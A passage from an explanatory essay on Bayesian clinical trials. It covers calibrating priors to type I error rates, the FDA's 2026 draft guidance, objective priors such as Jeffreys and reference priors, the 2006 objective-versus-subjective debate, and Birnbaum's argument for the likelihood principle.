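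This is harmless for a prior that somebody chose for convenience. But suppose the enthusiastic prior comes from an earlier trial of the same drug, in which 100 patients had an average of 0.2. With that prior and a threshold of 0.975, the new trial needs an average of only 0.070 to succeed, and has a 67% chance of success if the true effect is 0.1. Tuning lowers that chance to 29%, the same as without the earlier trial.

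Without tuning, the new trial would pass a drug with no effect 16% of the time, and a regulator may object to this. That error rate applies only if the drug has no effect, in which case the earlier average of 0.2 was a fluke. So how much weight the 16% deserves depends on how likely it is that the earlier evidence was misleading.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

The best-known tuned Bayesian design is probably the 2020 trial of BNT162b2, the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. About half of the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and researchers counted cases of COVID-19. The unknown quantity was the share of cases that would occur in the vaccine group. This share would be one half if the vaccine had no effect, and 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, if it prevented 30% of cases.

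The protocol gave this share a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior. Its mean is 0.41, which corresponds to 30% efficacy, and it carries the weight of only 1.7 cases. Success required a high posterior probability that efficacy was above 30%. The threshold was 0.995 at each of four interim analyses, planned for 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases, and 0.986 at the final analysis of 164 cases.

Zhou and Ji report that the designers chose the boundaries to keep the overall type I error rate at 2.5%. A type I error here means declaring success for a vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30%, rather than for one with no effect. With a single analysis and a prior this weak, a threshold of about 0.975 would have been enough, but the interim analyses required higher thresholds. The trial used the adjustment Zhou and Ji prefer, which is to leave the prior weak and raise the threshold.

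The trial would meet its criterion for success at the first interim analysis if no more than 6 of 32 cases were in the vaccine group, and at the final analysis if no more than 53 of 164 were. The final analysis actually had 170 cases, 8 of them in the vaccine group. Ignoring small differences in follow-up, the raw figures give an efficacy of 95.1%, and using the posterior mean instead gives 94.7%. The result was so lopsided that neither the prior nor the tuning affected the conclusion.

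### What regulators ask for

Designers tune mostly because regulators want them to. According to Arjas and Gasbarra, three regulatory documents call for Bayesian designs to respect a limit on the type I error rate: the FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, its 2019 guidance on adaptive trials (trials whose design can change as data come in), and the 2025 draft of E20, a guideline on adaptive trials from the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulators' standards. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation, but a company that has spent years on a trial has good reason to follow it.

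The FDA's January 2026 draft is more permissive. It starts from the usual frequentist practice of allowing a one-sided error rate of 2.5% across all of a trial's main and secondary questions. That is half the rate in Zhou and Ji's example, and under Pocock's rule a trial with five looks and a wide prior would need a threshold of about 0.992 to meet it. The draft then describes several ways to set the success criterion in a Bayesian trial.

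One option is to calibrate to the type I error rate, as described above. The FDA says this "may be appropriate" when designers use Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive trial rather than to combine sources of evidence. It may also be useful when the prior expresses a lack of information.

Another way to set the success criterion is to interpret the posterior probability directly, which the FDA allows when the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial. A designer can also derive the criterion from benefits, risks and losses, as in the subjective approach.

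For trials without calibration, the FDA asks for other measures of performance, including the chance of success averaged over a prior and the share of declared successes in which the drug works (discussed in a later section). It also asks for both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the effect.

The FDA accepts tuning through the prior, although Zhou and Ji advise against it. It writes that designers of adaptive trials calibrated to the type I error rate can use sceptical priors instead of changing the decision rule. It does not discuss how much a prior as tight as N(0, 0.054²) would distort the reported effect. It does want sponsors to evaluate the bias of their estimates and the coverage of their intervals, and these checks would quickly reveal the problem in the example above.

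When a trial borrows from earlier trials, the FDA rejects the type I error rate as a measure of how much the prior contributes. First, someone who borrows evidence of a benefit has already assumed that the evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the result by assuming no benefit. Second, many modern priors automatically borrow less when the new data disagree with the old. Yet the FDA also asks sponsors to simulate conflicts between prior and data, "including no effect in the target population". The share of simulated trials that succeed when there is no effect is a type I error rate. The change is that the draft sets no general limit on this rate for such trials.

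Trials could already borrow earlier data before 2026. The FDA gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment made from donated gut bacteria that prevents repeated *Clostridioides difficile* infections. The main analysis of its phase 3 trial used a Bayesian model that included data from a phase 2 trial, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

### Does the FDA still insist?

Arjas and Gasbarra find the 2026 draft very cautious, but welcome that it "no longer insists" on control of the type I error rate. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek take the view that the FDA still insists on such control unless the prior is informative.

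The wording fits Arjas and Gasbarra's reading better, since "may be appropriate" and "may be useful" are not demands. But the FDA describes the exempt trials as those where "a sponsor and FDA agree" that calibration isn't needed, so a company can propose to do without an error limit and the FDA can refuse. For a large trial with a weak prior, Gelman and colleagues are probably right about what the FDA would decide.

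In comments to the FDA, the biotechnology trade group BIO asked the agency to spell out when it expects calibration, according to *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Ji stresses in his guide for sponsors that Bayesian methods are allowed, but that sponsors also have to justify their success criteria and priors and evaluate the design's performance before the trial.

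The answer may also depend on which part of the FDA a company is dealing with. According to Wilson and Mortillo, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the centres for drugs and biological products wrote the draft, and the centre for medical devices has not adopted it. They note that the device centre was historically more welcoming to Bayesian designs than the other two, but has recently seemed more comfortable with those that sponsors can justify in frequentist terms.

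The FDA asked for comments within 60 days of publication. Arjas and Gasbarra still cited the document as a draft at the end of July 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Duke-Margolis' *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials* (2026) mentions new Chinese guidance on borrowing external information and a European Medicines Agency concept paper on Bayesian methods, with a fuller paper due to follow.

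### The reaction in 2026

Statisticians who favour Bayesian methods differed in how much they welcomed the FDA's draft guidance. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), on the website of the biostatistician Frank Harrell, welcomes it as the first time the FDA has put forward purely Bayesian measures of a design's performance. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), on Andrew Gelman's blog, reports a gloomier first impression, because the FDA lists calibration to the type I error rate as its first approach.

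JAMA ran two other commentaries, which *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) lists. Jack Lee, Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter called theirs "Embracing Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials". Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming (co-inventor of the O'Brien-Fleming rule), Holly Janes and Lori Dodd subtitled theirs "Protecting Scientific Integrity and Evidentiary Standards". Arjas and Gasbarra found opinions in the two pieces as divided as ever.

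Gelman and colleagues accept calibration for non-informative priors, because the analysis then works much like a frequentist one and they see no compelling reason to depart from current practice. They argue that when there is substantial prior information, the assumption of no effect may already conflict with what people know, so the type I error rate is no longer a meaningful measure of the design.

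They also argue that the FDA's existing decisions involve plenty of informal judgment, and that a written prior would at least be visible. As evidence, they cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency did not consistently refer to its own earlier reasoning.

Even someone who accepts priors can have reason to limit error rates. Zhou and Ji, drawing on the philosopher Greg Gandenberger, observe that a regulator's decision rule affects later drugs as well as the one under review. If a lenient rule lets useless drugs through, companies have more reason to test them. A regulator can also check an error rate without agreeing with the company about how promising the drug is.

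Gelman and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a sponsor could make the analysis too optimistic by choosing a favourable prior. They propose that the sponsor state the prior clearly and that readers and reviewers be able to assess its influence on the result. These rules are sensible, but they only require disclosure. A sponsor could follow both with the enthusiastic prior N(0.2, 0.1²), and a reviewer would see exactly how it made success easier. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the evidence behind the prior was good enough, which can't be determined from the type I error rate.

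## Can a formal rule make a prior objective?

A formal rule would remove the need to judge the evidence behind a sponsor's prior, which is hard. The designer would specify the structure of the trial, and the rule would produce a prior that nobody had chosen to suit themselves. Statisticians call such priors objective, default or non-informative. Bayes and Laplace both used a flat prior. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, points out that Bayesians worked this way for nearly 200 years before the subjective school became important.

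### Why "assume nothing" fails

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a drug's response rate θ and gives it a flat prior between 0 and 1. A colleague who knows just as little puts a flat prior on θ², the chance that two patients both respond. A third analyst puts a flat prior on the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), a common scale in regression models. All three then see the same data, in which 1 of 10 patients responds.

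| Flat on | Prior density for the response rate | Posterior mean | Probability that the rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² | proportional to θ | 0.231 | 56% |
| θ | constant | 0.167 | 32% |
| Log-odds | proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | 0.100 | 13% |

These attempts to assume nothing gave probabilities ranging from 13% to 56%. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², but no distribution is flat on both, so "use a flat prior" doesn't specify a prior until someone chooses the scale.

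Berger thinks this inconsistency rarely matters much in practice. He worries more that flat priors can produce posteriors with infinite total probability, as would happen to the log-odds analyst if none of the 10 patients responded.

### Jeffreys' rule

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives equivalent priors on every scale:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = −E[d² log p(x | θ)/dθ²]

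The Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply the log-likelihood of one patient's outcome x curves, averaged over the outcomes that could occur. If the analyst switches to another scale φ, the information becomes I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)². Its square root is √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|, and a probability density changes by the same factor, |dθ/dφ|. So the rule gives equivalent priors whether the analyst applies it to θ or to φ.

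For a yes/no outcome, log p(x | θ) is x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ). Its second derivative is −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². Since x has mean θ, the Fisher information is 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ), or 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of this, 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which gives the Beta(½, ½) distribution. It carries as much weight as data from one patient. With 1 responder in 10, it gives a posterior mean of 0.136 and a 23% probability that the rate is above 20%.

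This prior is densest near 0 and 1 because nearby rates are easier to tell apart there. With 100 patients, the observed rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but by only 1 point if it is 1%.

In the running example, where outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the information is 1 for every θ, so the Jeffreys prior is flat over the whole real line. Its credible intervals are identical to the frequentist confidence intervals. The wide prior N(0, 1) closely approximates the Jeffreys prior here, which also gives a rationale for using it.

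Jeffreys' rule works less well with several unknowns. If the standard deviation σ is unknown too, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². With five patients, 95% credible intervals from that prior contain the true mean in only about 92% of repetitions. Jeffreys himself preferred 1/σ here, which gives exactly 95%.

### Priors that match frequentist coverage

B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers proved in 1963 that, in models with one unknown, the Jeffreys prior gives credible intervals with almost exactly the right frequentist coverage. Their result concerns one-sided intervals, such as "θ is above L", for continuous outcomes. As the number of patients n grows, the gap between posterior probability and coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n with the Jeffreys prior, but generally only in proportion to 1/√n with other smooth priors. Statisticians call priors that achieve the 1/n rate matching priors.

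The difference shows in small samples. Suppose patients relapse at an unknown constant rate λ per month, and researchers follow five patients until all have relapsed. The Jeffreys prior for λ is proportional to 1/λ. With this prior, researchers can calculate a lower limit that λ exceeds with 95% posterior probability, and in repeated studies λ exceeds the limit calculated from each study exactly 95% of the time. With a flat prior on λ, λ is above the 95% lower limit in 88% of studies and below the 95% upper limit in 98%, because the flat prior raises estimates of the relapse rate.

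Berger describes a case in which a psychiatrist named Mossman wanted an interval for the probability that someone with a positive test has the disease. This probability depends on three unknown rates: how common the disease is, and how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Berger's method gives each rate a Jeffreys prior. The analyst draws a value of each rate from its posterior, calculates the probability of disease, and repeats these two steps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulated studies with 20 people for each rate, this interval and three frequentist ones were compared on how often they missed the true probability, with a target of 5%.

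| Disease rate, positives among the ill, positives among the healthy | Jeffreys priors | Log-odds method | Gart–Nam method | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 75%, 25% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 10%, 90%, 10% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 50%, 90%, 10% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Berger says that the Bayesian interval clearly did better than the others. That is fair overall, though two frequentist methods came closer to 5% in the first setting. The Bayesian method was also practical, since Mossman could run it in a spreadsheet after a few hours' work.

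### Reference priors and maximum entropy

José Bernardo proposed the reference prior in 1979 and later developed it with Berger. It is meant to leave as much as possible for the data to contribute. The designer measures how far an experiment is expected to move the posterior from the prior, using

expected gain = E[∫ p(θ | x) log(p(θ | x)/p(θ)) dθ]

and looks for the prior that makes this gain largest. For a single patient with a yes/no outcome, the answer is absurd. It puts half the probability on a response rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1, so that one patient settles the question. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the whole experiment k times and let k grow without limit. In ordinary problems with one unknown, this leads back to the Jeffreys prior.

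When a model has several unknowns, the analyst has to rank them by importance, and the ranking can change the prior. Berger notes that, for normal outcomes, the reference prior for the mean differs from the one for the mean divided by the standard deviation. So a drug trial's prior would depend on whether its report gave the drug's effect in the original units or as a fraction of the variation between patients. Berger replies that objectivity makes sense only relative to a model and a goal. Ghosh (2011), in *Rejoinder*, says the ranking could be daunting in complex models.

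Starting in 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes developed another rule, maximum entropy. It picks the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what the analyst knows, with spread measured by −Σ p log p. Suppose patients end a trial worse (−1), unchanged (0) or better (+1), and the analyst knows only that the expected score is 0.5. The rule gives probabilities of 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6%. For a continuous effect with a given mean and variance, it gives a normal distribution. The sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²) is therefore the maximum entropy prior for someone willing to state only a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

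Someone still has to supply the 0 and the 0.1. For continuous quantities, the measure of spread also depends on the scale, so the problem with flat priors returns. Christian Robert, in Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017), *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, says that Jaynes's solution depends on many subjective choices.

### Stein's example

Charles Stein showed in 1959 that flat priors that are harmless individually can give seriously wrong results together. Suppose researchers test 100 drugs, each in 200 patients, and every drug has a true effect of 0.05, so the sum of the squared effects is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25. With a flat prior on each effect, the 95% credible interval for each drug's effect has exactly 95% coverage.

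The sum of squares comes out far too high, though. Each observed average has a variance of 1/200 around the true effect, so squaring and adding the averages gives about 0.25 + 100/200 = 0.75. Each posterior also has a variance of 1/200 around its observed average, which adds another 0.5. Counting the noise twice in this way gives the sum a posterior mean of about 1.25, five times the true value, and a 95% credible interval from roughly 1.0 to 1.5. Over repeated sets of 100 trials, such intervals would almost never contain 0.25.

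Although each flat prior looks neutral about its own effect, together they strongly favor a large sum of squares, because nearly all of a 100-dimensional space is far from zero. Replacing them with the proper wide prior N(0, 1) barely helps, since the posterior mean is still about 1.24. One remedy is a reference prior that treats the sum of squares as the quantity of interest. Another is to give the 100 effects a common distribution with an unknown spread and estimate the spread along with the effects.

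That spread needs a prior too, and a careless choice can be worse than Stein's. Berger warns that a prior proportional to 1/τ² for the variance τ² of the effects gives a posterior with infinite total probability. Many analysts use a vague but proper version, which hides the problem, because the posterior concentrates more near zero as the prior gets vaguer. *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog about Berger's paper, still favors proper but vague priors and says analysts should check their models against the data. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Berger accepts proper priors that approximate a good objective one.

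### The 2006 debate

In 2006, *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's paper alongside Goldstein's *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006), which defends the subjective approach. The journal also published comments from other statisticians, including Kass, whose nine questions came up earlier. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayes a "dangerous heresy" and admitted that his inflammatory language was deliberate.

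Much of Berger's case is practical. Most people who use statistics are not statisticians and will not elicit priors. Even experts have little time, which he thinks is better spent building the model. In a study of car fuel economy with about 3,000 unknowns, his team elicited priors from statistically trained engineers, and different engineers' priors almost never overlapped. The team ended up using objective priors for most of the unknowns, including the most politically contentious ones.

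In his reply, *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics* (2006), Goldstein accepted default priors as a way to save work but objected to calling them "objective." People take the word to mean that the evidence would convince any reasonable person, whereas Berger used it only to describe how the analyst obtained the prior. Berger had argued that no other name would carry the same weight outside statistics. Goldstein answered that a money-back guarantee would carry weight too, but statisticians should not offer one unless they intend to honor it.

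By Goldstein's standard, whether a result is objective depends on the data. In the running example, the wide and sceptical priors lead to almost the same conclusion after 1,000 patients, that the drug works, and he would not much mind calling that conclusion objective. After 50 patients their results still differ substantially, and using the Jeffreys prior, which gives nearly the same answer as the wide one, would not remove the difference.

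Kadane (2006) answered no to all three parts of his title, *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?* He argued that an analyst who admits that a prior is personal has to persuade readers that it is reasonable, while one who claims objectivity tries to skip that step. Berger replied that reports almost never describe an elicitation in enough detail to persuade anyone, so readers end up trusting the analyst anyway. Berger's point is good for a study with 3,000 unknowns, but much weaker for a drug trial in which a single prior matters.

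Kadane suggested "interpersonal" as a better name than "objective", and Berger rather liked it. Arjas and Gasbarra now want to use a similar term, "inter-subjective", for subjective Bayes.

#### Foundations

Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, complained that objective Bayes has nothing like the theory that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage built for subjective probability. He compared looking for the perfect objective prior to looking for the Holy Grail. Berger's *Rejoinder* (2006) instead compares the work to collecting slivers of the holy cross, because it involves finding a good prior for one kind of problem at a time.

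Berger admits that objective priors can be incoherent in the betting sense. With the flat prior in the running example, the probability that θ is below the observed average is always one half. A bookmaker can exploit this by betting that θ is below the average when the average is positive, and above it when the average is negative. If the true effect is 0.1 and there are 200 patients, these bets win about 58% of the time. They win more than half the time whatever the true effect is, but the advantage almost disappears when the effect is large.

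Berger considers this test too strict for an analysis that is only meant to communicate what the data show. He adds that subjective Bayesians are not coherent in practice either, since an expert who gives quantiles for θ will almost certainly arrive at a different prior than if she had predicted patients' outcomes. His defence is reasonable for a published summary but weaker for a company deciding whether to invest, because the bookmaker profits by betting against the kind of overestimate that would cost the company money.

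#### Coverage or judgment?

Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, proposed a definition that Berger had avoided giving, under which a Bayesian method is objective if it has good frequentist properties. He argued for it with a short play in which a physicist has lost his Nobel prize because only 3% of the thousands of 95% intervals that a subjective Bayesian calculated for him contained the true values. The statistician replies that he guaranteed coherence, not coverage. Wasserman then asks readers to choose between a series of subjective analyses with poor coverage and a series that ignores all opinion but has good coverage, and says he would choose the second.

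Goldstein asked how so many intervals could have been wrong. With the sceptical prior N(0, 0.1²) and 200 patients, 95% credible intervals have about 3% coverage if the true effect is 0.6, which is six prior standard deviations from zero. To produce that many wrong intervals this way, someone would have to be that wrong thousands of times. Milder failures, such as the 61% coverage that results if the true effect is 0.3, are easier to believe, given how overconfident experts are.

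Berger was closer to Wasserman but would not require coverage. In some problems, any method that guarantees 95% coverage must occasionally report, with 95% confidence, that the unknown could be any number. Wasserman responds to such cases by requiring other properties as well as coverage, but that cannot help where the guarantee itself forces the silly answer.

Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, wanted both coherence and good predictions, and gave an example in which a default prior would have done badly. In a Scottish trial of 311 patients, reported in 1992, a clot-dissolving drug cut deaths after heart attacks by 49%. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter combined that result with a prior based on similar drugs and predicted that later evidence would show a reduction of about 27%. A review in 2000 estimated the reduction at about 17%. The informative prior brought the estimate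 much closer to the review's figure, though it was still too optimistic.

#### What each side conceded

Berger called himself "a complete subjective Bayesian" about the philosophy of reasoning. He also gave up on a completely coherent objective method for learning from data. He said that in many problems, such as choosing between models, the best we can hope for is an agreed convention.

Goldstein conceded that frequentist properties have some value when nobody has the time or skill for a full subjective analysis. Before seeing the data, everyone can agree that a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth, whatever their prior. He described an analysis based on this property as second best, but much better than nothing. When a full analysis was available, he considered its frequentist properties irrelevant.

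The remaining disagreement is largely about which problems deserve a full analysis. Berger says he worries most about the 99% of users who will never be sophisticated Bayesians. Goldstein is thinking of problems important enough to justify every effort. A large drug trial fits both descriptions, because the company runs it once at great expense, while the regulator reviews hundreds of trials and needs a routine procedure.

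### Are frequentist methods any more objective?

When Berger admits that choosing a model is subjective, he refers to "Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity", which he wrote with Donald Berry in 1988. The paper argues that frequentist results also depend on personal decisions, because frequentists choose a model, an error level and a stopping plan.

The stopping plan is the least obvious of these. Suppose 17 patients each try a drug and a placebo, and 13 do better on the drug. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing. If the researchers had planned to enrol 17 patients, the two-sided p-value is 0.049. If they had planned to continue until at least four patients had done better on each treatment, the same data give 0.021. The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping plan, because its formula averages over outcomes that could have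 occurred. The next section discusses the implications.

Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, argue that a frequentist probability is a feature of the world rather than of anyone's beliefs, but that somebody still has to decide which imaginary repetitions count. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, similarly argues that a p-value describes how well data agree with a model that the analyst specified. Whether that model is acceptable for some purpose depends on the analyst's knowledge, aims and values. Rovetta therefore replaces the phrase "given the assumptions" with "according to the assumptions specified by the analyst".

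Gelman (2024) argues in *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently “subjective”* that using background information to set a prior for a logistic regression is no more subjective than deciding to run a logistic regression.

This seems right about the word, but data can correct a model further than they can correct a prior. The outcomes of 200 patients show fairly well whether a normal curve fits. They show much less about whether N(0, 0.1²) was a good prior for θ, because the trial involves only one θ. An average of 0.6 would discredit that prior, but an average of 0.15 would be almost no evidence about whether its standard deviation should have been 0.1 or 0.2. Gelman and Hennig acknowledge that even unlimited data from a study would not determine the prior, but point out that analysts in many applications estimate priors from the frequencies in other data.

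### Replacing both words

Gelman and Hennig propose that statisticians stop using "objective" and "subjective" where possible and name the qualities they care about instead. They suggest replacing objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They add stability, meaning that conclusions should survive reasonable changes to the analysis. An analysis can have all of these qualities at once, whereas people usually treat "objective" and "subjective" as opposites.

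Under the list, both camps have more to justify. According to Gelman and Hennig's 2015 draft, an analyst who sets a tuning constant to 2.5 should explain how the choice serves the aims of the research, not merely call it "our belief". The published paper also criticises people who choose a method because it needs no tuning and so looks objective, without asking whether it suits the data.

The vocabulary is more informative than the labels when applied to the three designers who chose the prior N(0, 0.054²). The designer who tuned the type I error rate followed a widely accepted rule, which counts towards consensus, but can't connect the prior's 343 imaginary patients to anything observed. The designer who estimated the spread of effects from earlier trials can connect them to those trials. The assessment of the sceptic depends on whether the sceptic wrote down the reasons for doubt.

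Gelman and Hennig admit that some of the virtues conflict. A consensus prior can suppress the disagreement that awareness of multiple perspectives is supposed to preserve. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo suggested to them that "objective" could mean having all the good qualities together, which would keep the word and drop only its misuse. Sprenger's *Comment on “Beyond Subjective and Objective in Statistics”* (2017) links Gelman and Hennig's proposal to philosophers who see objectivity as a social achievement, in which openness about assumptions lets others criticise them.

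Other replies were less hopeful. Robert, writing with Gilles Celeux and colleagues, agreed that people should move past the dispute but doubted that new words would help, because most users of statistics can't or won't spell out their choices. He did not think consensus was a necessary virtue. He also objected that Gelman and Hennig had reduced objective Bayes to Jaynes's maximum entropy and left out priors with guaranteed frequentist properties, such as matching priors. Celeux warned that transparency is hard in complex models, where even the analyst may struggle to see how a prior affects the result.

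Jack Jewson pointed out that using Bayes' rule is also a choice when the model is only approximately right. The rule heavily penalises values of θ that make an observed outcome very improbable, so a few extreme patients can dominate the posterior. An analyst who cares mainly about typical patients could reasonably use a different updating rule, and should say so.

Julie Josse thought that statisticians leave their choices unexplained because nobody rewards them for explaining, not because they fear looking subjective. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance supplies some of that incentive for drug trials, because the agency expects sponsors to justify their priors. This includes non-informative priors, so a company that uses the Jeffreys prior would still have to explain why it suits the trial.

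## Does the frequentist-oriented approach contradict Bayesian foundations?

When a designer tunes a prior to a type I error rate, the prior depends on the number of planned looks at the data. Arjas and Gasbarra object that this conflicts with Bayesian foundations. They rely partly on the likelihood principle, the claim that all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity lies in the likelihood of the observed data. Under this principle, two experiments whose likelihoods differ only by a constant factor provide the same evidence.

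### Nine heads and three tails

In 1976, Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips popularized an example in which someone tosses a coin, gets 9 heads and 3 tails, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. She may have planned to toss it exactly 12 times or to keep going until the third tail.

If θ is the chance of heads and she planned 12 tosses, the data have probability 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because 9 heads and 3 tails can come in 220 orders. If she planned to stop at the third tail, the last toss has to be a tail, which leaves 55 orders and a probability of 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The first probability is 4 times the second at every value of θ, so under the likelihood principle her plan makes no difference to the evidence.

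The plan does change the p-value, as it did for the 17 patients in the previous section. With 12 planned tosses, the one-sided p-value is the chance of 9 or more heads from a fair coin, (220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.073. With the other plan, it is the chance of at least 9 heads before the third tail, which requires no more than two tails in the first 11 tosses. That chance is (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048 = 0.033. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin only under the second plan.

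A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets the same posterior from the same data whether the plan was to toss 12 times or to stop at the third tail, but the Jeffreys prior changes with the plan. It depends on the Fisher information from the whole experiment, which is proportional to the expected number of tosses. That number is 12 under the first plan and 3/(1 − θ) under the second. The prior is therefore proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) under the first plan and to 1/(√θ × (1 − θ)) under the second.

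| | 12 planned tosses | Stop at the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided p-value | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior | 0.731 | 0.760 |
| Probability that the coin favours heads, Jeffreys prior | 0.961 | 0.975 |

*Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) gives a medical version. The usual cancer treatment keeps 94% of patients alive for three months, and researchers try a new one on 100 patients, of whom two die. If the new treatment were no better than the old, the probability of two or fewer deaths would be 0.057, just above the 5% significance level. If the researchers had instead planned to enrol patients until the second death, and the 100th patient's death had been the second, the p-value would have been 0.016.

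People tend to find one side of this argument absurd, though not always the same side. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Savage's recollection of hearing from George Barnard in 1952 that stopping rules are irrelevant. Savage thought it a scandal that a professional could propose something so wrong, but later he could scarcely believe that anyone resisted it. Berger and Wolpert (1988) write in *The Likelihood Principle* that many Bayesians became Bayesians only because the likelihood principle left them little choice.

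### Birnbaum's argument

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two ideas that many frequentists accept. One is the sufficiency principle, according to which two outcomes of an experiment provide the same evidence about θ if they share a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on θ. For 12 tosses of a coin, the number of heads is such a summary, because the order of the tosses adds nothing.

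The other is the conditionality principle. If a chance event unrelated to θ decides which of two experiments to run, the evidence is the same as if the researchers had simply run the chosen experiment. *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, by Gandenberger, defends a version of it with an example in which two colleagues get the same reading from equally precise thermometers. One always uses his, while the other won hers in a coin toss and would otherwise have had a much worse one. If the toss mattered, the identical readings would be different evidence, a conclusion most frequentists also reject.

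Birnbaum's argument goes as follows for the coin:

1. Toss a separate fair coin to choose between the 12-toss plan and the third-tail plan.
2. Suppose the result is 9 heads and 3 tails. The odds that it came from the 12-toss plan are 4 to 1 whatever θ is, so knowing which plan produced it adds nothing about θ. By sufficiency, the result provides the same evidence in both cases.
3. By conditionality, getting this result from the 12-toss plan after the toss is equivalent to getting it from the 12-toss plan alone. The same holds for the third-tail plan.
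4. So the two plans provide the same evidence when they are run alone.

The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods. Birnbaum concluded that the likelihood function gives the whole evidential meaning of a result "without reference to the structure of E", where E is the experiment. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) reprints his wording and discusses a supposed counterexample he published in 1969, after changing his mind.

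### Disputes over the proof

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, objects to the way Birnbaum links the steps. A relation can hold between a first and second item, and between the second and a third, without holding between the first and third. For example, 2 and 6 have a common factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Evans argues that sufficiency and conditionality each connect some pairs of results, but neither connects the two coin plans directly. To reach Birnbaum's conclusion, someone who accepts both principles must therefore also accept the chain, and Evans sees no compelling reason to.

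Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that the principles concern equality of evidential meaning. If each result has a definite evidential meaning, and A's equals B's and B's equals C's, then A's equals C's. This seems a good answer to Evans, at least for someone who thinks that results have such a meaning.

Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, claims that a frequentist can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. In the combined experiment, a toss chooses the plan, so the p-value for 9 heads and 3 tails is the average of 0.073 and 0.033, or 0.053. Sufficiency holds there because both routes to the result give 0.053. Under conditionality, however, the frequentist must ignore the combined experiment and report 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan. Mayo argues that Birnbaum's conclusion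 requires basing the p-value for the same data both on the combined experiment and on the chosen plan alone, which is impossible.

Peña and Berger answer that Mayo has changed the sufficiency principle so that it concerns the output of a method, rather than the conclusion a person should draw, as in Birnbaum's version. A frequentist who reports 0.073 for one route and 0.033 for the other draws different conclusions from results that Birnbaum's version treats as equivalent. Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, says that Mayo has also misread the conditionality principle, and that the theorem is logically sound. If these critics are right, a frequentist can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by rejecting a premise as Birnbaum stated it.

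Gandenberger offers a new proof of the likelihood principle from different premises, designed to withstand attempts to restrict Birnbaum's premises. He does not think it refutes frequentist methods. It implies that p-values and error rates do not measure evidence, but Neyman and Pearson defended their tests as rules for acting, justified by long-run performance. Birnbaum himself, who wrote in 1975 of "the monster of the likelihood axiom", continued to favour frequentist methods because he thought likelihoods gave no control over the probability of a misleading result.

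Most of this dispute matters less to Bayesians, because constant factors such as 220 and 55 cancel in Bayes' rule. Another 2014 reply to Mayo, with the same title as Dawid's, argues that a form of the likelihood principle follows from conditional probability for anyone with a proper prior. So a Bayesian will conform to the principle, whether or not Birnbaum's proof works, unless the plan affects the prior.

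### The charge of inconsistency

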